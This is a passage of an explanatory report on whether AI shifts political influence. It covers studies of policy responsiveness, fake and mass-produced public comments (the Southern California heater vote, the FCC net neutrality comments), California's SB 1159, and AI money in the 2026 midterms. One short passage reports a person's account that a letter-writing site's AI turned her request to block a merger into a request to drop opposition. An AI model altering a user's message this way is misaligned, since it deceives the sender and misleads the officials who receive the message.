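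This makes it hard to identify capture from a company's public position. A developer that opposes a rule may be trying to avoid oversight, and one that supports it may be trying to keep out rivals. More informative details include whether the rule exempts small developers and whether the company lobbies to remove that exemption. AI could help the public find such details, since an agent can check every new draft for clauses that shut out competitors. But someone has to set the agent to work, so Olson's problem remains.

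### Whose preferences become policy

Stigler's theory is about industries, but other researchers have studied whether officials respond more to rich citizens than to others. In the most famous study, published in 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions about proposed US policies from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes (the 50th percentile) and high incomes (the 90th percentile), measured the positions of interest groups, and recorded whether the government adopted the policy within four years.

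They then estimated how strongly each group's preferences predicted adoption, both alone and with the other two groups' preferences held constant. Larger numbers mean a stronger link.

| Whose preferences | Considered alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| High-income citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Support among middle-income citizens predicts policy quite well when considered alone. The link almost vanishes when the model also includes economic elites and interest groups, and Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. But their "economic elites" are people at the 90th percentile of income, who are more like successful accountants than founders of AI companies, so the study provides little evidence about the very rich.

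#### The reply

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of rich and middle-income people agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 89.6%. On those proposals, following either group would have led officials to the same policy. The table shows the outcomes of the other 185.

| Who supported the proposal | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
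|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in favour, middle against | 107 | 40 | 67 |
| Middle in favour, rich against | 78 | 20 | 58 |

The rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%). That difference of 11 wins over 22 years, or one every two years, could easily be chance. The rich did better at getting new policies adopted. Of the proposals that only they supported, 37% passed, compared with 26% of those that only the middle supported. Not all of the rich's wins were conservative. For example, they won access to the abortion pill RU-486, which the middle opposed.

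Both results can be correct because the studies measured different things. Branham and colleagues looked at which side had a majority, while Gilens and Page looked at how strong support was. Even when the rich and the middle class were on the same side, proposals were about 10 percentage points more likely to pass if the rich supported them more. Still, Gilens and Page's original estimates are probably less certain than they look, because the two groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after adjusting for survey error, which makes it hard to tell whose preferences matter. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, adds that even where support differed between the groups, policy ended up about where it would have been if officials had followed the middle class and ignored the rich.

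Gilens has replied that getting what you want only because richer people want it too is no substitute for influence. For AI policy, his point matters most where the groups disagree. The accountants and the tenants, for example, might disagree about who should be liable for a wrongful rejection.

#### Evidence from Europe

The pattern appears in Europe as well as the United States. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, combined surveys of about two million people in 30 European countries on roughly 3,000 policy proposals between 1978 and 2017. They measured how well policy five years later matched each income group's preferences. For example, when 60% of a group supported a proposal, the group scored 60 if the government adopted it and 40 if it didn't. The average score was 53.7 for the poorest fifth, 55.1 for the middle 60% and 57.1 for the richest fifth.

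The 3.4-point gap was small but consistent. The rich scored higher than the poor on 64% of the proposals and in 92% of the years. Persson and Sundell caution that their data show how well policy matches opinion but don't show who caused the match.

*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), a review of 1,163 estimates from 25 studies, found that most studies show policy favouring the rich, but that the size of the gap depends heavily on the statistical model. The predicted chance of the most extreme result, that policy follows the rich and goes against the poor, was 8% in models that considered each income group separately and 59% in models that included several groups at once. Contrary to what many researchers expected, the gaps were smaller in the United States than in other rich democracies.

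Researchers don't know why policy matches the preferences of high earners better than those of poorer people, so it is hard to say whether AI could change this. *Poor choices?* (2025), which covers nearly 300,000 people in 32 European countries, found that high earners were more likely to vote and more often chose parties that shared their views. These differences did not explain the gap, so a chatbot that helped poorer people choose a party would probably not close it. Persson and Sundell mention that members of parliament tend to come from better-off groups. If these members share the views of people like themselves, better letters from tenants won't help much either.

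Policy may also match well-off people's preferences more closely because they are better informed. The 2021 review describes a Danish study in which the closer match apparently came from their greater knowledge of standard economic policy, not from greater power. If that is the main reason, AI that informs poorer people could narrow the measured gap without giving them more influence.

### The slow route

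The slow route works only if AI makes income or wealth more unequal and the people who gain turn their money into political influence.

Barr's speech covers the economic side, describing scenarios without predicting which will happen. AI could widen inequality by replacing workers, by rewarding those who use the most advanced and expensive models, or by concentrating profits in a few AI companies. He thinks the leading companies' advantage could become unprecedented, partly because AI helps to develop better AI. AI could instead narrow inequality if less experienced workers gain most or if it creates new and better-paid jobs.

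A levelling effect at work would not rule out the slow route, because wealth could become more concentrated even as the gap between workers shrinks. Suppose AI lets weak accountants work as well as strong ones. Their pay may become more equal, but competition could push down their fees, and much of the gain would then go to their clients and the owners of the AI.

Bell and Korinek (2024), summarising their *Journal of Democracy* article in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, argue that high inequality damages democracy by increasing elite influence, corruption, populism and discontent. A weakened democracy is less able to reduce inequality through taxes and other policies, so inequality grows further. They warn that this loop could speed up quickly after a shock, such as AI displacing workers on a large scale. They recommend guiding AI towards work that complements people, strengthening unions,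 publicly financing campaigns and limiting "revolving doors" between government and industry.

Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, thinks such a loop is already partly under way in the United States. He argues that AI would have done less harm in the 1950s or 1960s, when wealth was less concentrated and regulation was stronger. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, similarly argues that the rich can outbid everyone else for influence over politicians and the media. Neither paper measures how much influence an extra dollar buys, and Krugman allows that AI might provoke a backlash against the rich.

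In European data, Persson and Sundell found no sign that the gap between rich and poor grew with economic inequality. The gap was also not related to campaign finance rules, union membership or voter turnout, which casts some doubt on several of Bell and Korinek's remedies. But the estimate for inequality is imprecise. The results are compatible with the gap growing by about 1 point or shrinking by almost 2 when a country's Gini coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.35. The coefficient runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all the income).

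These studies also can't detect the influence of the very rich, because surveys include too few of them. The richest fifth of Europeans are mostly professionals and managers, so even large changes in what a few hundred AI investors can buy would not show up in that group's answers. The slow route is therefore more plausible for company owners than for skilled workers in general, but there is little direct evidence either way.

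The fast route could affect a draft rule within a 60-day comment period, while the slow route would take years, by which time governments may have settled the basic rules for AI. The delay may be short for the AI industry itself, which can already spend its wealth on lobbying or election campaigns.

### What the theories predict about AI policy

The theories make different predictions, although some of them overlap.

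| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, money and civic skills | AI narrows gaps in written participation more than gaps in donations. People who gain time or skills take part more | People who get AI tools take part no more than similar people without them |
| Collective action | AI companies organise early and fight over details. Large groups do so mainly through existing organisations | Many new groups form among people with small stakes, and they win |
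| Regulatory capture | Rules cost large developers little or keep out their rivals | Large developers face costly rules that they opposed, while small ones are exempt |
| Unequal responsiveness | Where income groups disagree about AI, policy follows the affluent somewhat more often | Policy follows middle- or low-income people at least as often in such cases |
| Slow route | Owners of AI wealth gain influence as their wealth grows | Their wealth grows, but their success in politics does not |

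These theories are easiest to tell apart when affluent and middle-income people want the same AI rule and the industry opposes it. If such rules keep failing, the reason can't be that policymakers respond more to affluent citizens, because affluent citizens are losing too. Capture or the industry's better organisation would be a more likely explanation, and giving ordinary people better chatbots would help only if it also helped them organise.

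## What AI does to comments, complaints and letters to government

AI could most easily help people with little money or schooling through written submissions, because it is best at drafting and a letter costs almost nothing to send. For the same reasons, submissions are easy to mass-produce.

### From a submission to a decision

A consultation usually starts when an agency publishes a draft with a deadline for comments. Staff sort the comments, pick out the points that might change the draft, and summarise them for the board or official who decides. In California, a state agency that holds no hearing on a rule must still accept written statements, and local bodies must let the public speak at regular meetings, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026).

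In principle, one letter that shows why a definition won't work should count for more than a thousand that only say "I oppose this". US federal agencies have to answer the significant points people raise, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored one. But board members who hold elected office also read comments for signs of what their voters think, so the number of letters matters to them too.

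AI changes how much work it takes to find a proposal, understand it and comment on it. The tenants' group in the invented case can't read every agency's notices, but an AI agent could check them each morning. Objector, a British service that the Assembly committee describes, helps people understand and respond to planning applications. It looks for grounds for objection, ranks them by likely impact, and writes letters and speeches for the planning committee. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their own estimate, hundreds of hours on a planning dispute near their home.

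AI also makes it easier to send many versions of the same message. Campaigns have long used form letters, but staff can recognise identical text and treat it as one argument with many signatures. If a model words every letter differently, staff have to read them all to learn that they make the same point. At two minutes each, reading 20,000 emails would take one person about 17 weeks of full-time work.

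Agencies can also use AI to sort public feedback. Sousa, Machado and Vaz (2025), in *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation*, describe how Hamburg's DIPAS system groups it by theme. One lesson from Hamburg was to keep each summary linked to the original statements. Without those links, a summary of the main themes could easily leave out a loophole that only one commenter noticed.

### The Southern California heater vote

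The best-known American case of suspected AI-written comments involved proposed rules on heaters rather than on AI. Staff at the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, had spent nearly two years on two rules to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The targets rose from 30% electric in 2027 to 90% by 2036, and manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

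On June 6, 2025, the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments, but it had received more than 20,000 emails against these rules through CiviClick, a company that called itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The Los Angeles Times uncovered the source of the emails through public records requests. GovTech reprinted the story under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

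#### How the campaign worked

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He and the company's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the work in a sponsored article in Campaigns and Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick used its own database to contact over half a million people in the region. When the district amended the rules halfway through, staff pointed out that the emails were about the old version, so the campaign started again and produced three times as many emails.

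If each email came from a different person, about 4% of the people contacted sent one. Writing was therefore a small part of the campaign, which also needed a list of half a million residents, six months and enough money. Clevinger named poor funding and planning as the main reason such campaigns fail. A chatbot would give the tenants' group good letters but not the list. A campaign that forges names doesn't need to recruit real residents, which is one reason it matters so much whether the emails were authentic.

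#### Whether the emails were genuine

District staff had noticed oddities. One email thanked the agency's own executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

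The district correctly said this was too few to judge the whole batch. If everyone who didn't reply had really written, under 2% of the emails would be false, or about 350 of 20,000. If the five who replied were typical, the share would be 60%, though with so few replies it could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. People who discover a forgery may also be more likely to answer.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments. Clevinger has denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI to personalise messages. In the sponsored article he had boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" instead of form letters. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district never concluded that AI had generated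 the comments.

#### Whether they changed the vote

Nobody has shown that the emails changed the outcome. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant with an incentive to claim credit, said in a sponsored article that they made "the ultimate difference". Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), by a UCLA writer who watched the meeting, reports that many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One said that some of his constituents were ready to run him out of town. The board members may have meant the people who appeared to have sent the emails, or people they had met.

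The board had other reasons to vote no. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The utility Southern California Gas had urged mayors to send letters and pass resolutions against the rules. A US attorney had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. But one changed vote would have made it a tie, so a modest influence could have mattered.

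The campaign's funding source is unknown, and Klink didn't answer the newspaper's questions about it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas, but that doesn't show that Sempra paid.

#### Calls for an investigation

In February 2026, environmental and health advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). In March, 22 state and local elected officials made the same request to the attorney general and four district attorneys. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote that month. The Assembly committee described the case at length in June without mentioning an investigation, so the public still doesn't know how many of the names were false.

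The officials' letter also covered a second campaign, in the San Francisco Bay Area. A group organised by the Bay Area Council used the Speak4 platform to email air regulators, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. According to a Sierra Club (2026) press release, a watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 were sent in people's names without their consent. This is better evidence of forgery than the check in Southern California, but it doesn't show that AI wrote the text. The emails went privately to board members, so opponents could not see or answer them at the time.

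AI tools can also change what a person is trying to say. In August 2026, a site run by Neighbors for Strong Communities offered to help Californians write to the attorney general, who was suing to stop Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, Antell (2026) says she typed a sentence thanking him for trying to block the merger, and the site's AI turned it into a request to drop his opposition. This is one person's account, but it suggests that confirming that a real person sent a message isn't enough to establish what that person thinks.

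### Fake comments before chatbots

The US government had received fake comments on a far larger scale before ChatGPT was released. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The New York attorney general concluded in a 2021 report that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

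About 8.5 million comments came from a campaign against net neutrality funded by the broadband industry. Its contractors supplied the names of people who had never agreed to comment. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) notes that some of those people were dead. Three of the contractors later agreed to pay a total of $615,000. A 19-year-old college student submitted over 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, using software that made up names and addresses.

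The student submitted nearly as many comments as an entire industry, without its money or a language model. Fake comments were therefore already cheap to produce in large numbers, and they did not stop the commission from repealing the rules. AI mainly makes fakes harder to spot, since 20,000 individually worded comments are harder to group than millions that repeat the same phrases. AI may also matter more at local agencies, where nobody expects a campaign of that size.

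### California's new law

State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 on February 18, 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its story. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0 in August, and the Senate agreed to the final version 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30. The announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), describes the law as making clear that comments at local government meetings must come from real people. Like most California laws, it should take effect on January 1.

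GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the law, which does three main things:

- It says that AI systems and agents are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and the coast.
- It bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.
- It lets people use AI for their own dealings with government, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

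The effect may be small. The Assembly committee noted that no agency was already treating AI as a person. The ban on impersonation covers only AI, so if Clevinger is telling the truth, it would not apply to the heater campaign, even if many of the names were false. The section containing the ban sets no penalty. Agencies may use detection tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide, but the committee says those tools cover audio, images and video, so they would be little help with emails.

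Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy argued that officials would lack clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans, and that checking would intrude on privacy because Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition worried about the bill's effect on reporters and researchers who use AI to send records requests to many agencies. The committee then added the clause that protects people's own use of AI, which answers part of the objection.

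The volume limit could still work against small groups. Suppose a tenants' organiser has an AI agent ask 400 cities for their contracts with the developer, far more requests than one person would ordinarily send. A company could send as many without AI by having 20 employees send 20 each. Local governments backed the law because they reasonably fear being swamped, but a limit on AI-assisted requests has the least effect on organisations that can pay staff to send them.

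### Evidence that AI helps people complain

The best evidence that AI helps ordinary people deal with institutions comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Someone whose bank won't refund a wrong charge can complain to the bureau, which forwards the complaint to the bank for a response. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) studied about 687,000 of these complaints and estimated from word patterns that the share of text written with AI's help had reached roughly 18% by late 2024.

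The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees, at 19.9% compared with 17.4% in better educated areas. Surveys of AI use find the opposite. One possible explanation is that the surveys cover everyone, while Liang and co-authors looked only at people who had decided to complain. Among those people, the ones who find formal writing hard have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. But the figures describe areas, and the complaints in a less educated area may come from its most educated residents. The share was much lower in rural areas than in urban ones, at 10.9% compared with 18.2%.

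AI also seems to improve the results. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin and co-authors ran an AI detector on more than a million complaints to the bureau from 2015 to 2024. Complaints written with AI were more likely to win relief, such as a refund. Because people who use AI might have better cases, the researchers used a statistical method designed to isolate the effect of AI, and still found one. In separate experiments, participants were more willing to compensate the writer of a complaint when AI had edited the text.

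These studies show that AI can help people who already want to complain, including people in less educated places, but they don't show that it does much to narrow the gap in relief between places. If AI raised a user's chance of relief by 10 percentage points, a 2.5-point difference in AI use between areas would narrow that gap by only a quarter of a point. People who complain also compete with each other less than people who comment on a rule, since a bank can refund every customer with a good case.

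#### Help with budget proposals

In participatory budgeting, residents propose and vote on projects for part of a public budget. Porto Alegre, Brazil, started the practice in 1989. Sousa and colleagues report that it gave poorer residents more of a voice than traditional political channels did, though the poorest still took part less. They want São Paulo to build an AI assistant into its online platform, Participe+, to help residents turn ideas into workable proposals. A resident may know that a street floods, for example, but not which department is responsible or what a drain costs.

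This is a plausible use of AI, but Sousa and colleagues describe expected benefits, not measured results. Moving online raised participation in São Paulo's budget process from 2,097 people in 2019 to 12,354 in 2020, when the pandemic also stopped people from meeting in person. The higher total doesn't show whether poorer residents joined in proportion. More proposals also compete for the same money, so helping everyone write better proposals would not fund more drains.

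### Letters to legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested in 2020 whether legislators could tell AI-written letters from human ones. They emailed about 32,000 letters on six issues, including guns and health care, to more than 7,000 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, a language model from that year, wrote the rest. Legislators answered the AI letters almost as often as the students' letters, and the response rates differed by less than 2 percentage points.

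That result dates from a time when few legislators had reason to suspect that AI had written a letter. Current models write far better than GPT-3, which should make their letters harder to recognise, but officials have also become warier. The experiment measured replies, and a polite reply from a legislator's assistant is weak evidence of how the legislator will vote. Repeating the experiment with today's models would be more useful if researchers first warned some legislators about AI letters, because they could then measure whether suspicion also makes legislators less likely to reply to real constituents.

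Officials can expose fake messages by replying to them. In North Carolina in 2025, two county commissioners answered emails that supported a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick was also involved in that campaign, according to Takemura.

### Voters who ask chatbots

AI also affects what people know before they vote or write to anyone. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). This could help people who don't have time to follow politics, if the answers are right. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots'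 answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. A wrong deadline probably harms first-time voters most, because they have no earlier experience to check it against.

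### What a letter is worth when anyone can write one

Part of a letter's value comes from the effort behind it. Cabaldon, a former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on "some friction" to show how much people care, and that officials can't tell what matters to the public if AI removes that effort.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a rule affects 10,000 people, 500 of them badly and the rest only slightly.

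| | Writing takes an hour | Writing takes a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Badly affected people who write | 20% | 40% |
| Other people who write | 1% | 10% |
| Letters from badly affected people | 100 | 200 |
| Letters from others | 95 | 950 |
| Share of letters from badly affected people | 51% | 17% |

Twice as many of the badly affected people now write, but an official who picks a letter at random is much less likely to pick one of theirs. The total has grown from 195 letters to 1,150, although every letter is genuine and nobody's opinion has changed.

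Letters that contain checkable information should keep their value. If a tenant explains that screening software confused her with someone else and attaches the record, it doesn't matter how long the letter took to write. The same goes for a comment that points out two contradictory definitions. AI may increase the number of such comments, since it helps people see which facts are relevant. Agencies that use comments to find mistakes therefore have more to gain from AI than those that use them to gauge opinion.

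Once officials stop trusting the volume of comments, they will probably give more weight to people they know and people who turn up in person. The developer in the invented case can meet officials, hire a former regulator or threaten to sue. The accountants have an association that the office has dealt with for years. The tenants have fewer alternatives. Their organisers can speak at a hearing, but a tenant who works shifts may lose a day's pay to attend. Kelly Hickler, a planner, told Planning Magazine that online comments brought in people with caring responsibilities, disabilities or shift work. If agencies discount those comments, outsiders could lose influence even though AI helps them write better letters.

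How bad this gets depends partly on how agencies verify comments. Some are considering systems to screen out AI-generated text, according to Bloomberg, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). That seems like the wrong approach, since it would block a comment from a tenant who used a chatbot because her English is poor, but miss a forged letter that a human wrote. It is fairer to check that the named person exists and agrees with the letter. Brazil did this for a national planning exercise by linking its platform to the government's single login. About 1.5 million people took part, and Sousa and colleagues report that the login prevented malicious attacks.

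The United States has no comparable national login, and some tenants would hesitate to identify themselves to the state. Hickler suggests asking only for something like a ZIP code, which is easy to fake but puts few people off. Another option is to verify people and then let them comment anonymously. The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission. Plummer fears that such barriers will discourage real people too.

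Verification also can't make commenters representative of the public. An agency that wants to know what the public thinks would do better to run a survey or ask a group of randomly chosen citizens, and use written comments to find problems in the draft.

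## Who shapes AI policy now

AI companies and investors first spent heavily on US congressional elections in the 2026 midterms. Their spending, the outcomes of bills they support and local ballot results are more direct evidence of influence than the number of letters an agency receives.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counts about $250 million from the AI and cryptocurrency industries together. News reports often quote that total, but crypto groups spent more than two-thirds of it.

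| | AI super PACs | Crypto super PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $79 million | $170.5 million |
| House and Senate seats | 68 | 100 |
| Spent to help Democrats | $50.2 million | $45 million |
| Spent to help Republicans | $28.8 million | $125.5 million |

This split is based on what each group campaigns on, but some donors support both causes. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a page in White's database of political money, shows that AI industry sources gave $23.8 million to Fairshake, the largest crypto political network.

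*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes how the AI money came mainly from two networks that disagree about regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and other large donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which announced a $20 million donation in February 2026. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

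AI industry sources contributed $75.1 million to Leading the Future, according to Citation Needed, compared with about $24.3 million for Public First and its two party arms, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. These figures may exclude money that passed through organisations that hide their donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

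AI donors also gave directly to politicians and parties. The same database lists $207 million in federal contributions from the industry, including $42 million for Donald Trump.

### What the money achieved

The two networks fought hardest over a House seat in New York City. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The Intercept counted slightly less, a combined $21.3 million, which was 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

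Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore kept one supporter of AI regulation out of Congress but did not put an opponent of regulation in his place. Public First lost despite spending nearly twice as much. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

By the morning after the November election, news organisations had called 12 competitive races in which AI or crypto groups had spent money. The side these groups backed lost nine of them, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The groups spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

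However, this result mostly reflects crypto spending. The amounts White lists for the nine losses add up to about $7 million from AI groups, out of $74.7 million in total. Crypto groups spent $64 million on one race, trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Without Ohio, more of the combined money would have gone to winners than to losers. The table shows how much AI groups spent on the main races that White and Stan describe.

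| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million (White) or $4.8 million (Stan) for Darline Graham, from Leading the Future's affiliates | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Rogers lost |
| Alabama's 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost in November |
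| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| North Carolina's 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, from Leading the Future. $612,000 against her in the general election, from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado's 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First. $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in his primary, from the pro-regulation You Can Push Back | Rutinel beat Evans |

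These losses don't show that the money had no effect. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that most of the losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. If the spending cut a candidate's losing margin from eight points to five, the table would still count the race as a loss. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but most of the Republicans its own side backed also lost.

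Super PACs also spend for reasons other than changing election results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) classifies 105 of the 171 contests in which AI and crypto groups spent money as safe bets. White thinks the groups were buying or rewarding loyalty in those contests and padding their win rates. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92% after the election, but White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats. If the spending does buy loyalty, the effect should appear in how the winners vote on AI bills, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027.

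Some of the industry's leaders seem disappointed. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and members of Congress planning to run in 2028 know that.

### Lobbying and official consultations

AI developers have reported spending much less on lobbying than on elections. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic spent $720,000. Both companies have grown enormously since, so they probably spend much more now. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, but that covered all its interests, from children's safety to taxes. Many companies outside the AI industry also lobby on AI. OpenSecrets, which compiles US disclosures, counted 648 companies lobbying on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023.

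Lobbying may still have more effect per dollar than advertising. A $5 million advertising campaign can fail to elect a senator, while a lobbyist with a small fraction of that budget can urge a senator's staff to narrow a bill's definition of "developer". Lobbying disclosures show a company's total spending and the bills it lobbied on, but not what it asked for or whether it succeeded.

Official consultations are open to many more people. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. Most came from individuals, and the rest from companies, trade associations, universities, charities and state and local governments. If every comment had counted equally, individuals would have had the most influence on the plan.

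The plan, published that July, was closer to what parts of the industry had asked for. OpenAI had proposed federal relief from state AI laws in its comment, and under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on funding. But the administration already favoured less regulation, so it might have included this provision without hearing from OpenAI.

About 1,000 participants, including model developers, smaller businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, helped develop the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. Participants could comment on the drafts, but the model developers were also invited to separate workshops with the experts.

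There was good reason to hold the workshops, since the developers would have to follow the code and knew best how their models worked. But the workshops also gave a handful of companies more contact with the drafters than hundreds of other participants had. Even so, not all the developers got what they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the final code. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of influence in either case. Assessing influence would require comparing successive drafts with what each group had asked for.

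### Attempts to override state AI laws

The industry's clearest defeat has been in Congress, which has repeatedly failed to block state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but again failed to get the ban through Congress. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order itself can't repeal them.

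Later proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

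The Senate draft from September went further. Stan reports that it would let the government block unsafe models and also give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. By the end of the month, talks between the parties had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden the state laws, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Senate Democrats are debating how to pass AI guardrails quickly, as the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports. A new federal law could still replace some state rules, but it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

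This was at most a partial victory for ordinary people over the industry. In 2025, 40 state attorneys general publicly opposed the ten-year ban, and they have better access to senators than a tenants' group does. The ban's opponents also had the easier task, because they only had to stop a bill. The difficulty of passing bills in Congress protected state laws from the industry, but it has also held up the federal safety rules that most Americans say they want. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a relatively weak one on electricity costs.

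### Data centres on the ballot

Opponents of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, have had more direct success. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. They took the more restrictive side in 40 (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts of power. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments.

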